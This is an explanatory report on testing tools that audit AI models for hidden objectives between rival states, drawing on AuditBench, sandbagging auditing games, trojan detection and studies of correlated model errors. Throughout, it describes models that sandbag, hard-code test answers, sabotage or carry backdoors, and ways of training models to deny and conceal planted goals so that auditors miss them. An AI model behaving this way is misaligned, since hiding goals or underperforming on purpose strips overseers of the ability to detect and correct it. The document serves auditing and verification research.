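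Many of these models described their planted behaviour when asked, which would make the test too easy. When Sheshadri and colleagues put a set of probing questions to them, the demonstration-trained models confessed about 9 per cent of the time and the document-trained models about 51 per cent. To suppress these confessions, they built an automated questioner to extract them, had a language model rewrite the replies without the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. A stronger form of this training, which also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, cut the rates to about 1 and 2 per cent respectively. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

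Builders have to check that the planting worked, because if a model lacks the objective it is labelled as having, an interpreter that correctly reports no such objective will be marked wrong. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened AuditBench models built on a smaller base model for how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, and used seven of them in their own tests.

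Training can also leave accidental marks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models sometimes wrote the user's next message as well as their own reply. The fault appeared in about 20 per cent of the 11,060 transcripts they scanned, almost always in models that had received the stronger training against confession. They traced it to errors in the training data, corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. If a test had included clean models without this fault, an interpreter could have scored well by detecting the fault, without learning anything about the models' objectives. Clean models therefore need the same base model and the same kinds and amounts of training as the models with planted objectives. For example, a model trained on documents about attacking radar stations might be matched with one trained on the same number of documents about repairing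 them.

### What an investigator agent found

AuditBench tests an investigator agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent knew that each target model had a planted behaviour, but not which one. The behaviours ranged from flattering every user to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent questioned the target, writing up to 25,000 tokens itself, and then listed up to ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table gives the success rates for some of these sets.

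| What the agent had | Successful runs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, and batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0 |
| Chat, and batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2 |
| Chat, and batches of replies with the opening words already written | 51.6 |
| Chat, and summaries of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Chat, and a change to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3 |

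A helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time for the three best tools. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded in about 35 per cent of runs, no more often than with chat alone.

The results depended heavily on how the builders had trained the target. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on document-trained models, perhaps because continuing raw text resembles their training. The hardest targets had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confession. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A state hiding an objective could train its model the same way, so the overall figure of 58 per cent is too optimistic for an inspection.

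Tools that read or change the target's internals did worse than the best questioning tools. On the easiest targets, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On targets with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. They did help with particular behaviours. For example, one of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation only when users discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, in eight with sparse autoencoder features, and in 14 with an activation oracle.

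Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap: a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Agents often neglected a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs where they could give the target raw text to continue, they never did. Noisy tools also misled them. The change meant to increase honesty often made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating these false confessions. In other runs, the agents had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles.

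Two states should test the complete interpreter, including the agent and all its tools, because good scores for the parts don't guarantee an accurate verdict. More capable agents may narrow the gap between the parts' scores and the accuracy of the verdict. A list of prohibited objectives would remove some guesswork, but the interpreter would still have to find the situations in which a model acted on one of them.

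A successful run in AuditBench means that one of ten guesses was right. An inspecting state could not act on a report that named ten possible objectives, nine of them wrong. If only one guess counted, the success rate would be the same or lower. AuditBench's main test also does not measure the false-alarm rate, because all 56 targets had a planted behaviour. The agent's instructions encouraged it to finish with nearly ten candidates if the evidence supported that many, so it might well have listed several for a model without one too.

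### Why the test needs clean models

A tool can outperform others on models with planted objectives and still raise many false alarms. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small add-on, trained on hundreds of models with known behaviours, that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. In the paper's comparison on AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent for the next best tool. But the add-on often reported behaviours from its training when attached to models that didn't have them. With it attached, two models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, described sandbagging in 33 per cent of their answers, while comparable models that didn't sandbag described it in about 16 per cent.

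*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that included clean models designed to look suspicious. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign, and gave some of them harmless oddities, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. Another team, which did not know how its opponents had trained the models, had 160 person-hours to classify them. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three benign models, so it got one model out of five right. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

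An interpreter can look good or bad depending on which benign models the test includes. In Anthropic's January 2026 test, Bowman and an auditing agent together distinguished three saboteurs from two benign models. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the benign models, though he saw some warning signs in those too. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur, partly because the benign models misbehaved more than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the released version.

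Kane and colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to tell even closely matched models apart. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a matched control that behaved well whatever the instructions. Ten kinds of trick prompt failed to distinguish the models from their controls. The researchers then trained both members of each pair on open examples of the bad behaviour, but let only 5 per cent of the adjustable weights change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour was faster than its control at learning to show that behaviour in general. An inspecting state could try this if the agreement let it train a copy of the target, and could use the list of prohibited objectives to choose the examples. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared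 the method with others in a realistic audit.

The largest blind tests of this kind were for trojans, also called backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started in 2020. Its test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Outside groups submitted detectors, and government staff ran them on models the groups had never seen, using machines disconnected from the network.

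False alarms were a major problem throughout, because a detector could mistake a badly trained network for one sabotaged with a trojan. The test teams made their models as accurate as they could to reduce such mistakes. Detectors' performance also varied greatly between sets of models. One method, which examined statistics of the weights, scored 0.99 on one set of malware-detection networks but 0.72 on a later set. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of the models were small, and the largest had about 9 billion weights.

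### A sealed exchange between rivals

In all these tests, the builders and the inspectors wanted the same thing. Two rival states could adapt the procedure so that each secretly builds test models for the other's interpreter:

1. Each state publishes a hash of its finished interpreter and a hash of the real model it will submit for inspection.
2. Each state builds its test models and publishes a sealed answer for each one.
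3. The states exchange the test models inside a sealed facility. Each interpreter examines the rival's models without a network connection, and both sides record the verdicts.
4. The states open the answers and count the errors.

To seal an answer, the builder publishes

Hash(model's fingerprint, answer, r)

where r is a long random number that the builder keeps secret until the end. The builder cannot then change the answer without changing the hash. Without r, the rival could compute the hash for "planted" and for "clean" and see which one matched.

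Both states have to commit to their real models before the test, because each state learns from the results which of its methods of concealment got past the rival's interpreter. A state that could still change its real model would then use one of those methods. For the next inspection, the states would need improved interpreters and a new exchange.

A builder can prove that it planted an objective by revealing an input that makes the model act on it. The other state can then run the model on that input to check. Taylor and colleagues used a similar rule to decide which models qualified for their test. A sandbagging model qualified only if a password raised its score on at least one task by 10 percentage points or more. The benign models could not score more than five points below the models they came from, and a referee checked them for signs of bad behaviour.

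A builder cannot prove that a model is clean. The builder might label a model with a planted objective "clean" so that the interpreter's correct verdict would count as a false alarm. It might also mislabel a model by mistake, since Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that resemble deliberate trojans. The states could let the interpreter's owner challenge a "clean" label by finding an input that makes the model carry out a prohibited attack. The interpreter's verdict would then not count as a false alarm.

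A state that planned to cheat would have a reason to submit models whose planted objectives are easy to find, because it would want its rival to trust a weak interpreter. The states could require every model to hide its objective from an agreed baseline, such as an investigator agent that can only chat with it. They could also reward a high score, for instance by using the better-scoring interpreter for later joint inspections, so that submitting easy cases would help the rival's interpreter win. Neither rule is enough alone, since a model might only just get past the baseline, and a cheat might gladly let a weak interpreter win.

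The inspecting state should test its interpreter both on models built by the rival and on models built by a separate team of its own, and judge it by the worse of the two results. If the interpreter does much better on the rival's models, the rival probably submitted easy ones. A cheating rival could still save its best method of concealment for its real model, so these tests may understate how often the interpreter would clear a model with a hidden objective.

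An honest state fears a false accusation, so it will want to know whether harmless peculiarities in its own models could trigger one. It can find out by submitting clean models with similar peculiarities, which makes the test of false alarms more demanding.

### How many models are enough

Suppose an interpreter misses a fraction p of planted-objective models. If its results on different models are independent, it has a chance of (1 − p)^n of catching all n models in a test. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the largest miss rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

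(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When an interpreter gets a perfect score, its miss rate may still be above zero. The upper bound on that rate, with 95 per cent confidence, is the rate above which an interpreter would get a perfect score less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Models caught, with none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 60 | 4.9 per cent |
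| 299 | 1.0 per cent |

If the interpreter misses none in a large test, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of models. A single miss means the test must be much longer, because the interpreter then needs 92 catches in 93 models to keep the bound at 5 per cent.

By this rule, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 63 per cent, even though all three saboteurs at Anthropic were caught. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 78 per cent, because only two benign models were tested, though both were cleared. Taylor and colleagues likewise say they cannot offer statistical guarantees from the ten models in their practice and final games.

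Bounding both of an interpreter's error rates at about 5 per cent would take 60 models with planted objectives and 60 clean ones, so a mutual exchange between two states would need 240 models. Bounds of 1 per cent would raise the total to 1,196. IARPA's programme shows that a government can produce thousands of small networks, but its largest set of language models contained only 147. The models are easier to build if the builders start from one base model and train a small add-on for each objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

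However, the formula assumes that the test models are independent, and models made in this way may all be easy or hard for the same reason. Running an interpreter 16 times on one model measures its consistency on that model only. The 56 models in AuditBench share one base and 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated models would. In the worst case, 60 models made by the same recipe provide no more evidence than one. Builders should therefore vary the base, the objective, the trigger and the training method. The formula also treats the test models as a random sample of the models the interpreter will face, but a rival chooses its real model deliberately.

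## From a test score to confidence about the rival's real model

A test shows how often an interpreter catches objectives that somebody planted for the purpose. To act on a verdict of "clean", the inspecting state needs another figure, the probability that the rival's real model has a hidden objective even though the interpreter cleared it. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let p be the probability of a hidden objective before the inspection, d the detection rate (the share of models with a hidden objective that the interpreter flags) and f the false-alarm rate. After a verdict of "clean", the probability is

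p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the inspecting state's analysts put p, the probability before testing that the rival's model has a hidden objective, at 20 per cent, and the interpreter has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have a hidden objective. The interpreter would clear 10 of those, along with 760 of the 800 models without one. So 10 of the 770 cleared models, or 1.3 per cent, would have a hidden objective.

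The 95 per cent detection rate comes from test models, and detection may be worse on the rival's model. The table shows how the result, in per cent, changes with the detection rate if p and f stay the same.

| Detection rate on the real model | Probability after "clean" | Probability after "prohibited objective" |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.3 | 83 |
| 65 | 8.4 | 76 |
| 35 | 15 | 64 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |

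At a detection rate of 35 per cent, a clean verdict barely changes what the analysts already believed. At 5 per cent, the interpreter flags guilty and honest models equally often, so its verdict is uninformative. The row for 65 per cent also applies to a state that thinks 95 and 35 per cent are equally likely, because 65 is their average. An error in the false-alarm rate, f, matters much less here. If f were 30 per cent instead of 5, the figure of 1.3 per cent would rise only to 1.8.

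Medical researchers know this problem as spectrum bias. Some studies of a new diagnostic test recruit patients and healthy people separately. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients then tend to be the sickest and the others the healthiest, which makes the test look better than it is. The article cites a review of 184 studies that found this design overstated performance about threefold. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) found in a study of 1,781 women that the accuracy of cervical smears varied with age, the setting of the study and the result of a virus test. Such differences can change the probability of disease after a given result. The medical comparison is incomplete, however, because a rival can choose how to train its model and could try to make the test fail.

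### The traces that planting leaves

Builders often plant an objective by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves a mark on the model's activations even when it reads something unrelated. They studied 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

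δ = average of (h_planted − h_original)

They then translated δ into a list of words. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed. One model had developed a preference for cats after being trained on lists of numbers. The words translated from its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they amplified δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

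An agent that had this material and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the material did so for 39 per cent, even with fifty prompts. The trace probably arises because every training example concerns the same subject. If all the examples are about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced that part of the activations with the original model's, the planted models became worse at predicting their training texts, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web pages.

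*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes how such a trace spoiled a test. Slocum had planted false facts in models so that auditors could practise finding them. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and found that the false facts always showed up in the model's internal activations, even before anyone asked a relevant question.

Some planted models show signs of the planting in their ordinary output. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined 18,584 texts written by the document-trained AuditBench models built on a smaller base. About 15 per cent mentioned the fictional AI or its fictional maker from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of these, 41 per cent were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. Other researchers disputed the post's wider claim that planted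 models are badly damaged, but one of them agreed that the planted behaviour was too conspicuous for a good audit test.

Broad training leaves much less to find. Minder and colleagues detected little or no trace of the general training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Mixing unrelated text into the data used to plant facts also weakened the trace. When the mix was half unrelated text, their agents no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5 for any model they tried, although some of those models also learned the planted facts less well.

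A rival that hurriedly added a hidden objective to a finished model might leave the same kind of trace, and inspectors who had an earlier version of the model could look for it. In this respect, planted models are more like a cheating rival's model than one that developed a bad aim by accident. But a careful rival could read the same research and train its model differently.

### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

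Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the choice of training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models with about a billion weights: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military topics. They produced 61 models using seven training methods.

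For six of the methods, the researchers trained a finished model further on demonstrations, documents, or pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference training), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, they repeated a stage of a model's original training with some of the data altered, so the model learned the behaviour along with everything else. They adjusted the training so that, for each behaviour, nearly all the versions showed it about equally often. Differences in readability would then reflect how a model had acquired the behaviour rather than how strongly it showed it.

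They also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, which guards against subliminal learning. The table shows how often, in per cent, an investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1 |
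| Direct training, mixed into the original training | 10.8 |
| Distillation, average for all trained teachers | 16.3 |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9 |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Distillation from a teacher with preference training | 5.6 |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easy to read partly because their training text is unnatural in style. A student model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, in which the behaviour appears among everything else the teacher would normally write. Distillation also takes little compute, so a state would not need to repeat much of its model's training to make a hidden behaviour harder to read.

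No simple rule predicted which models would be readable. The ranking of methods changed with the behaviour, the base model, the source of the training data and the tool. Adding unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder for the oracle to read in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had found that it reduced readability much more consistently. The researchers also tried shuffling the order of the training data for one behaviour. This made little difference, so chance during training probably does not explain the variation.

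The drop from 41.1 to 16.3 per cent is a proportional loss of about 60 per cent. If an interpreter that detected 95 per cent of test models had the same loss on a rival's model, its detection rate would be about 38 per cent, close to the 35 per cent in the example. This is only an illustration, because the models were small and their behaviours harmless. On the other hand, the tools generally did best when they could compare a model with its original, which a rival might refuse to provide.

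### Test models that are damaged

Planting a behaviour can also make a model worse at other things, which may make an interpreter's score too low. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models, which made yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule. The models scored 86 per cent of their base model's mark for conversation and 47 per cent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked.

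The researchers then planted the same rules by preference training, which did less damage. The logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, where the correlation between a model's general knowledge and how readily the logit lens revealed its behaviour was 0.76.

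Behaviours were sometimes harder to read in less damaged models. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients in copies of a general-purpose chat model. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in racially biased models that kept more of their medical knowledge, but less in gender-biased models that kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so the damage may not be the cause. Still, a state that tested its interpreter on damaged models could not assume that the resulting score was too high or too low.

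They recommend preference training, followed by blending the planted model's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted

A smaller q brings the model closer to the original. For a model biased by patients' age, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below the required level at 0.6. Wang and colleagues advise against adding ordinary chat data unless there is another reason to, because it changed the style of the written reasoning in their models. In one group, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent in the original. Minder and colleagues, however, recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible, so builders have to decide which kind of artificial mark matters more for the interpreter they are testing. Wang and colleagues also warn that a builder could optimise a model for their measures of realism without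 making it realistic.

### Planted habits and real plans

A planted model can resemble its original in every other way and still differ from the model a state fears. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which an AI tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead when threatened, and have no intention of misleading her.

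A test model trained to attack radar stations might only react to the word "radar". An interpreter that detected this reaction might miss a model that planned an attack and waited for the right moment. An agreement that bans conduct would prohibit both models, but the interpreter's score on one would be a poor guide to its performance on the other.

Builders can test whether a model is planning or acting on reflex by changing the circumstances. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and is not trying to influence what the owner believes. The builders of the radar model could tell it that the station was an empty decoy. A model that planned to disable the other side's defences should then leave the station alone, while a model with a reflex would still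 attack.

Training a model on documents may give it a belief as well as a habit, but builders still have to check that it holds the belief. That check is harder once they have trained the model to deny the belief. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector developed on simple cases might also work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody can currently show this, and that costly steps based on a detector's result, such as pausing a model's deployment, require such evidence first.

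### A test with nothing planted

Inspectors can avoid some of these difficulties by testing an interpreter on behaviour that arose naturally. Karvonen and colleagues did this in *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), which studied predictions of how edits to a prompt would affect behaviour. For each odd behaviour, their AI agent tried 5 to 15 edits. The correct prediction was "yes" if an edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. The researchers left out the cases in between.

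The correct answers come from running the model, so nobody has to know what its builders wanted. Two states could use this test on the real models they submitted, without assuming that some other model resembled those models. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2.

The three tools in the study gave no advantage over reading the transcript, although the same kinds of tools had helped auditors with planted models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what auditors can look for. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active as the reply begins but appears nowhere in the conversation. Natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the conversation, such as the names of a function's inputs, so there is no such concept to find. The tools also only read activations, and inspectors who could change them as well might do better.

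Even a good result would not give inspectors the detection rate they need to apply Bayes' rule. The test covers behaviour that the inspectors have already seen, and a model waiting for a secret code would not show its hidden behaviour. A rival might also leave its model's ordinary behaviour easy to explain and conceal only the attack. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a model could try the edits without an interpreter. They defend the test as a substitute for cases that nobody can check. If a tool cannot explain behaviour whose cause an experiment can confirm, inspectors have less reason to trust it when no experiment is possible.

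### Making the test closer to the real inspection

The agreement could require each state to make some test models by repeating a late stage of its real model's training with a prohibited objective mixed into the data. These models would share the real model's design and most of its training history, which matters because Szablewski and colleagues found that readability depends on both the base model and the data. Each state would have to pay for the extra training and let inspectors verify the process, perhaps by replaying parts of it. A state could still cheat by hiding its real objective with a method it had not used in the test models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including distilled models, which would add difficult cases at lower cost.

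The states should also look at the interpreter's score for each method. Suppose it detects 95 per cent of the models made by six methods and 35 per cent of those made by a seventh. Its average is 86 per cent, which would leave a 3.4 per cent probability of a hidden objective after a clean verdict. But a rival that knew the interpreter's weakness would use the seventh method, which would raise that probability to 15 per cent. The inspecting state should use the lower detection rate unless it has good reason to think the rival could not use that method.

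Worst-case scores need more models because each method has to be tested separately. Bounding the miss rate at 5 per cent takes about 60 planted models per method, or 420 for seven methods, and the interpreter would have to catch every one. With only a few models per method, the lowest score might reflect bad luck. Even a large test covers only the methods that the builders thought of, so a rival with an unknown method could evade the interpreter more often than the worst case suggests.

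The states would have to repeat the test for each new generation of models. The same methods ranked differently on the two base models that Szablewski and colleagues used, so a score from last year's models might not apply to this year's. Retesting also gives the rival more chances to learn which methods defeat the interpreter. The inspecting state could reduce this risk by keeping some of its own test models and their results secret.

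### What failure on an easy test shows

An easy test can still identify a bad interpreter. Suppose an interpreter detects only 40 per cent of models whose planted objectives leave obvious traces. The inspecting state would have little reason to expect a better rate on a model that a rival had trained to hide its objective. Even if the rate stayed at 40 per cent, a clean verdict would only reduce the probability of a hidden objective from 20 to about 14 per cent. The states could reject such an interpreter before paying for more realistic models.

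Planted models can also make a test harder than reality. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes realistic models, which help researchers understand how a problem arises, from severe ones, which are close to the worst case and so give a cautious estimate of how well a method works. AuditBench's builders made their models severe by training them not to confess, and found that tools that helped on easier targets often failed on these. Cloud and Slocum add that a conspicuous trace may sometimes be realistic, since an AI that was really scheming might also represent its aim where that aim was irrelevant.

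The findings of Wang and colleagues complicate the case for rejecting an interpreter after one failure. The behaviour may have been hard to read because planting it damaged the model. Before rejecting the interpreter, the states should compare the test models with their originals on ordinary tasks. If the difference is large, they should repeat the test with undamaged models.

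## Comparing the verdicts of separately built interpreters

A state that doubts its interpreter can have a second one examine the same model. A second verdict of "clean" adds little assurance if both interpreters tend to miss problems in the same models.

Suppose each interpreter misses a fraction p of the models that have a hidden objective. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same models. By the definition of correlation, the probability that both miss is

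p² + r p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both interpreters miss the same model by coincidence, and the second is the chance added by shared errors. If p is 5 per cent and r is 0, both miss the same model 0.25 per cent of the time, and the second interpreter has a 5 per cent chance of missing a model that the first has missed. If r is 0.5, those figures rise to 2.6 per cent and 52.5 per cent.

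The analysts in the earlier example put the probability of a hidden objective at 20 per cent, and their interpreter had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Suppose a second interpreter has the same error rates, and that false alarms are correlated to the same degree as misses. Out of 100,000 models, 20,000 would have a hidden objective. If errors are independent, both interpreters would clear 50 of those and 72,200 of the honest models, so the probability of a hidden objective after two clean verdicts is 0.07 per cent. If the correlation r is 0.5, they would clear 525 and 74,100, and the probability is 0.7 per cent. It was 1.3 per cent after a single clean verdict, so a second interpreter cuts the risk almost twentyfold if errors are independent, but only by about half if r is 0.5.

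### Why adding interpreters stops helping

Misses may be correlated because some models defeat every interpreter. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, splits an AI's error rate into a common part and an individual part. For an inspection, let c be the share of hidden-objective models that every interpreter misses, and q the chance that any one interpreter misses one of the rest. The probability that n interpreters all miss is then

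c + (1 − c)qⁿ

Setting c to about 2.6 per cent and q to 2.5 per cent gives the same miss rate of 5 per cent and correlation of 0.5 as before. The table shows, in per cent, what happens as the state adds interpreters. The last column assumes that false alarms follow the same pattern.

| Interpreters | All miss, independent errors | All miss, shared cause | At least one flags an honest model, shared cause |
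|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.63 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 2.57 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 2.56 | 14.1 |

If the interpreters share a cause of error, adding a second one removes nearly all the individual error, but no number of further interpreters can bring the figure below c. Each additional interpreter also has its own chance of accusing an honest state.

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, their combined votes carry about as much information as those of k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. This number cannot exceed 1/r, so if r is 0.5, a hundred interpreters would provide no more information than two independent ones.

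### Separate programs for one missile-defence problem

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority output. The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

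The programs then ran on a million random test cases. Individually, six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and in the early analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of 180 degrees, and forgot that the angle can also be zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing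 removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. These circles are not always the same. Programs from different agent systems often failed on exactly the same cases.

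Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the large individual errors, but some groups shared a fault.

An agreement's definition of a prohibited objective would serve as the specification. If engineers in both countries misread it in the same way, their interpreters could miss the same models even if the engineers never communicated.

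### How often language models make the same mistakes

Interpreters are likely to start from large language models, which often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

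These percentages are not values of r. They count identical wrong answers after both models have failed, whereas two interpreters that clear the same guilty model always give the same wrong answer. An inspecting state needs to know how often they fail on the same models in the first place. One measure of that compares how often two systems are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

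(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If the observed figure is 91 per cent, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two interpreters with the same error rate, the measure equals r.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreements and to use the probabilities a model gives to each answer. They used it to compare each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. In a separate test, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling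 for those models' accuracy. An interpreter might be similarly lenient towards a target that resembles it.

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that models' errors overlap heavily. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such question. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched that of most of 100 people. Some of the questions are open to dispute, but Kohli got a similar result when the judges chose the better of two answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

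The evidence on newer and stronger models is less consistent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, the opposite of the trend Kim and Goel found. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, the five most similar pairs of models all came from a group of weaker Chinese models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs.

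Correlation also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks and reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. None of these tests involved reading another network, so two states would have to measure r for their own interpreters.

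### Why rival states' interpreters might share blind spots

Two rival states have some protection against shared errors because their engineers work apart and keep secrets from each other. But their models probably learned from much of the same public web text, and their engineers read the same research. If both states followed the published recipe for activation oracles, for example, both tools might have the same tendency to guess. If they also built the oracles from copies of the same target, the two oracles would start with identical weights.

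Distillation is harder to detect from outside. A model distilled from a competitor's may pick up its mistakes and perhaps, through subliminal learning, other traits. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public connection between the two. A state that wants an independent second opinion therefore cannot assume that an interpreter is independent because it comes from a different company or country.

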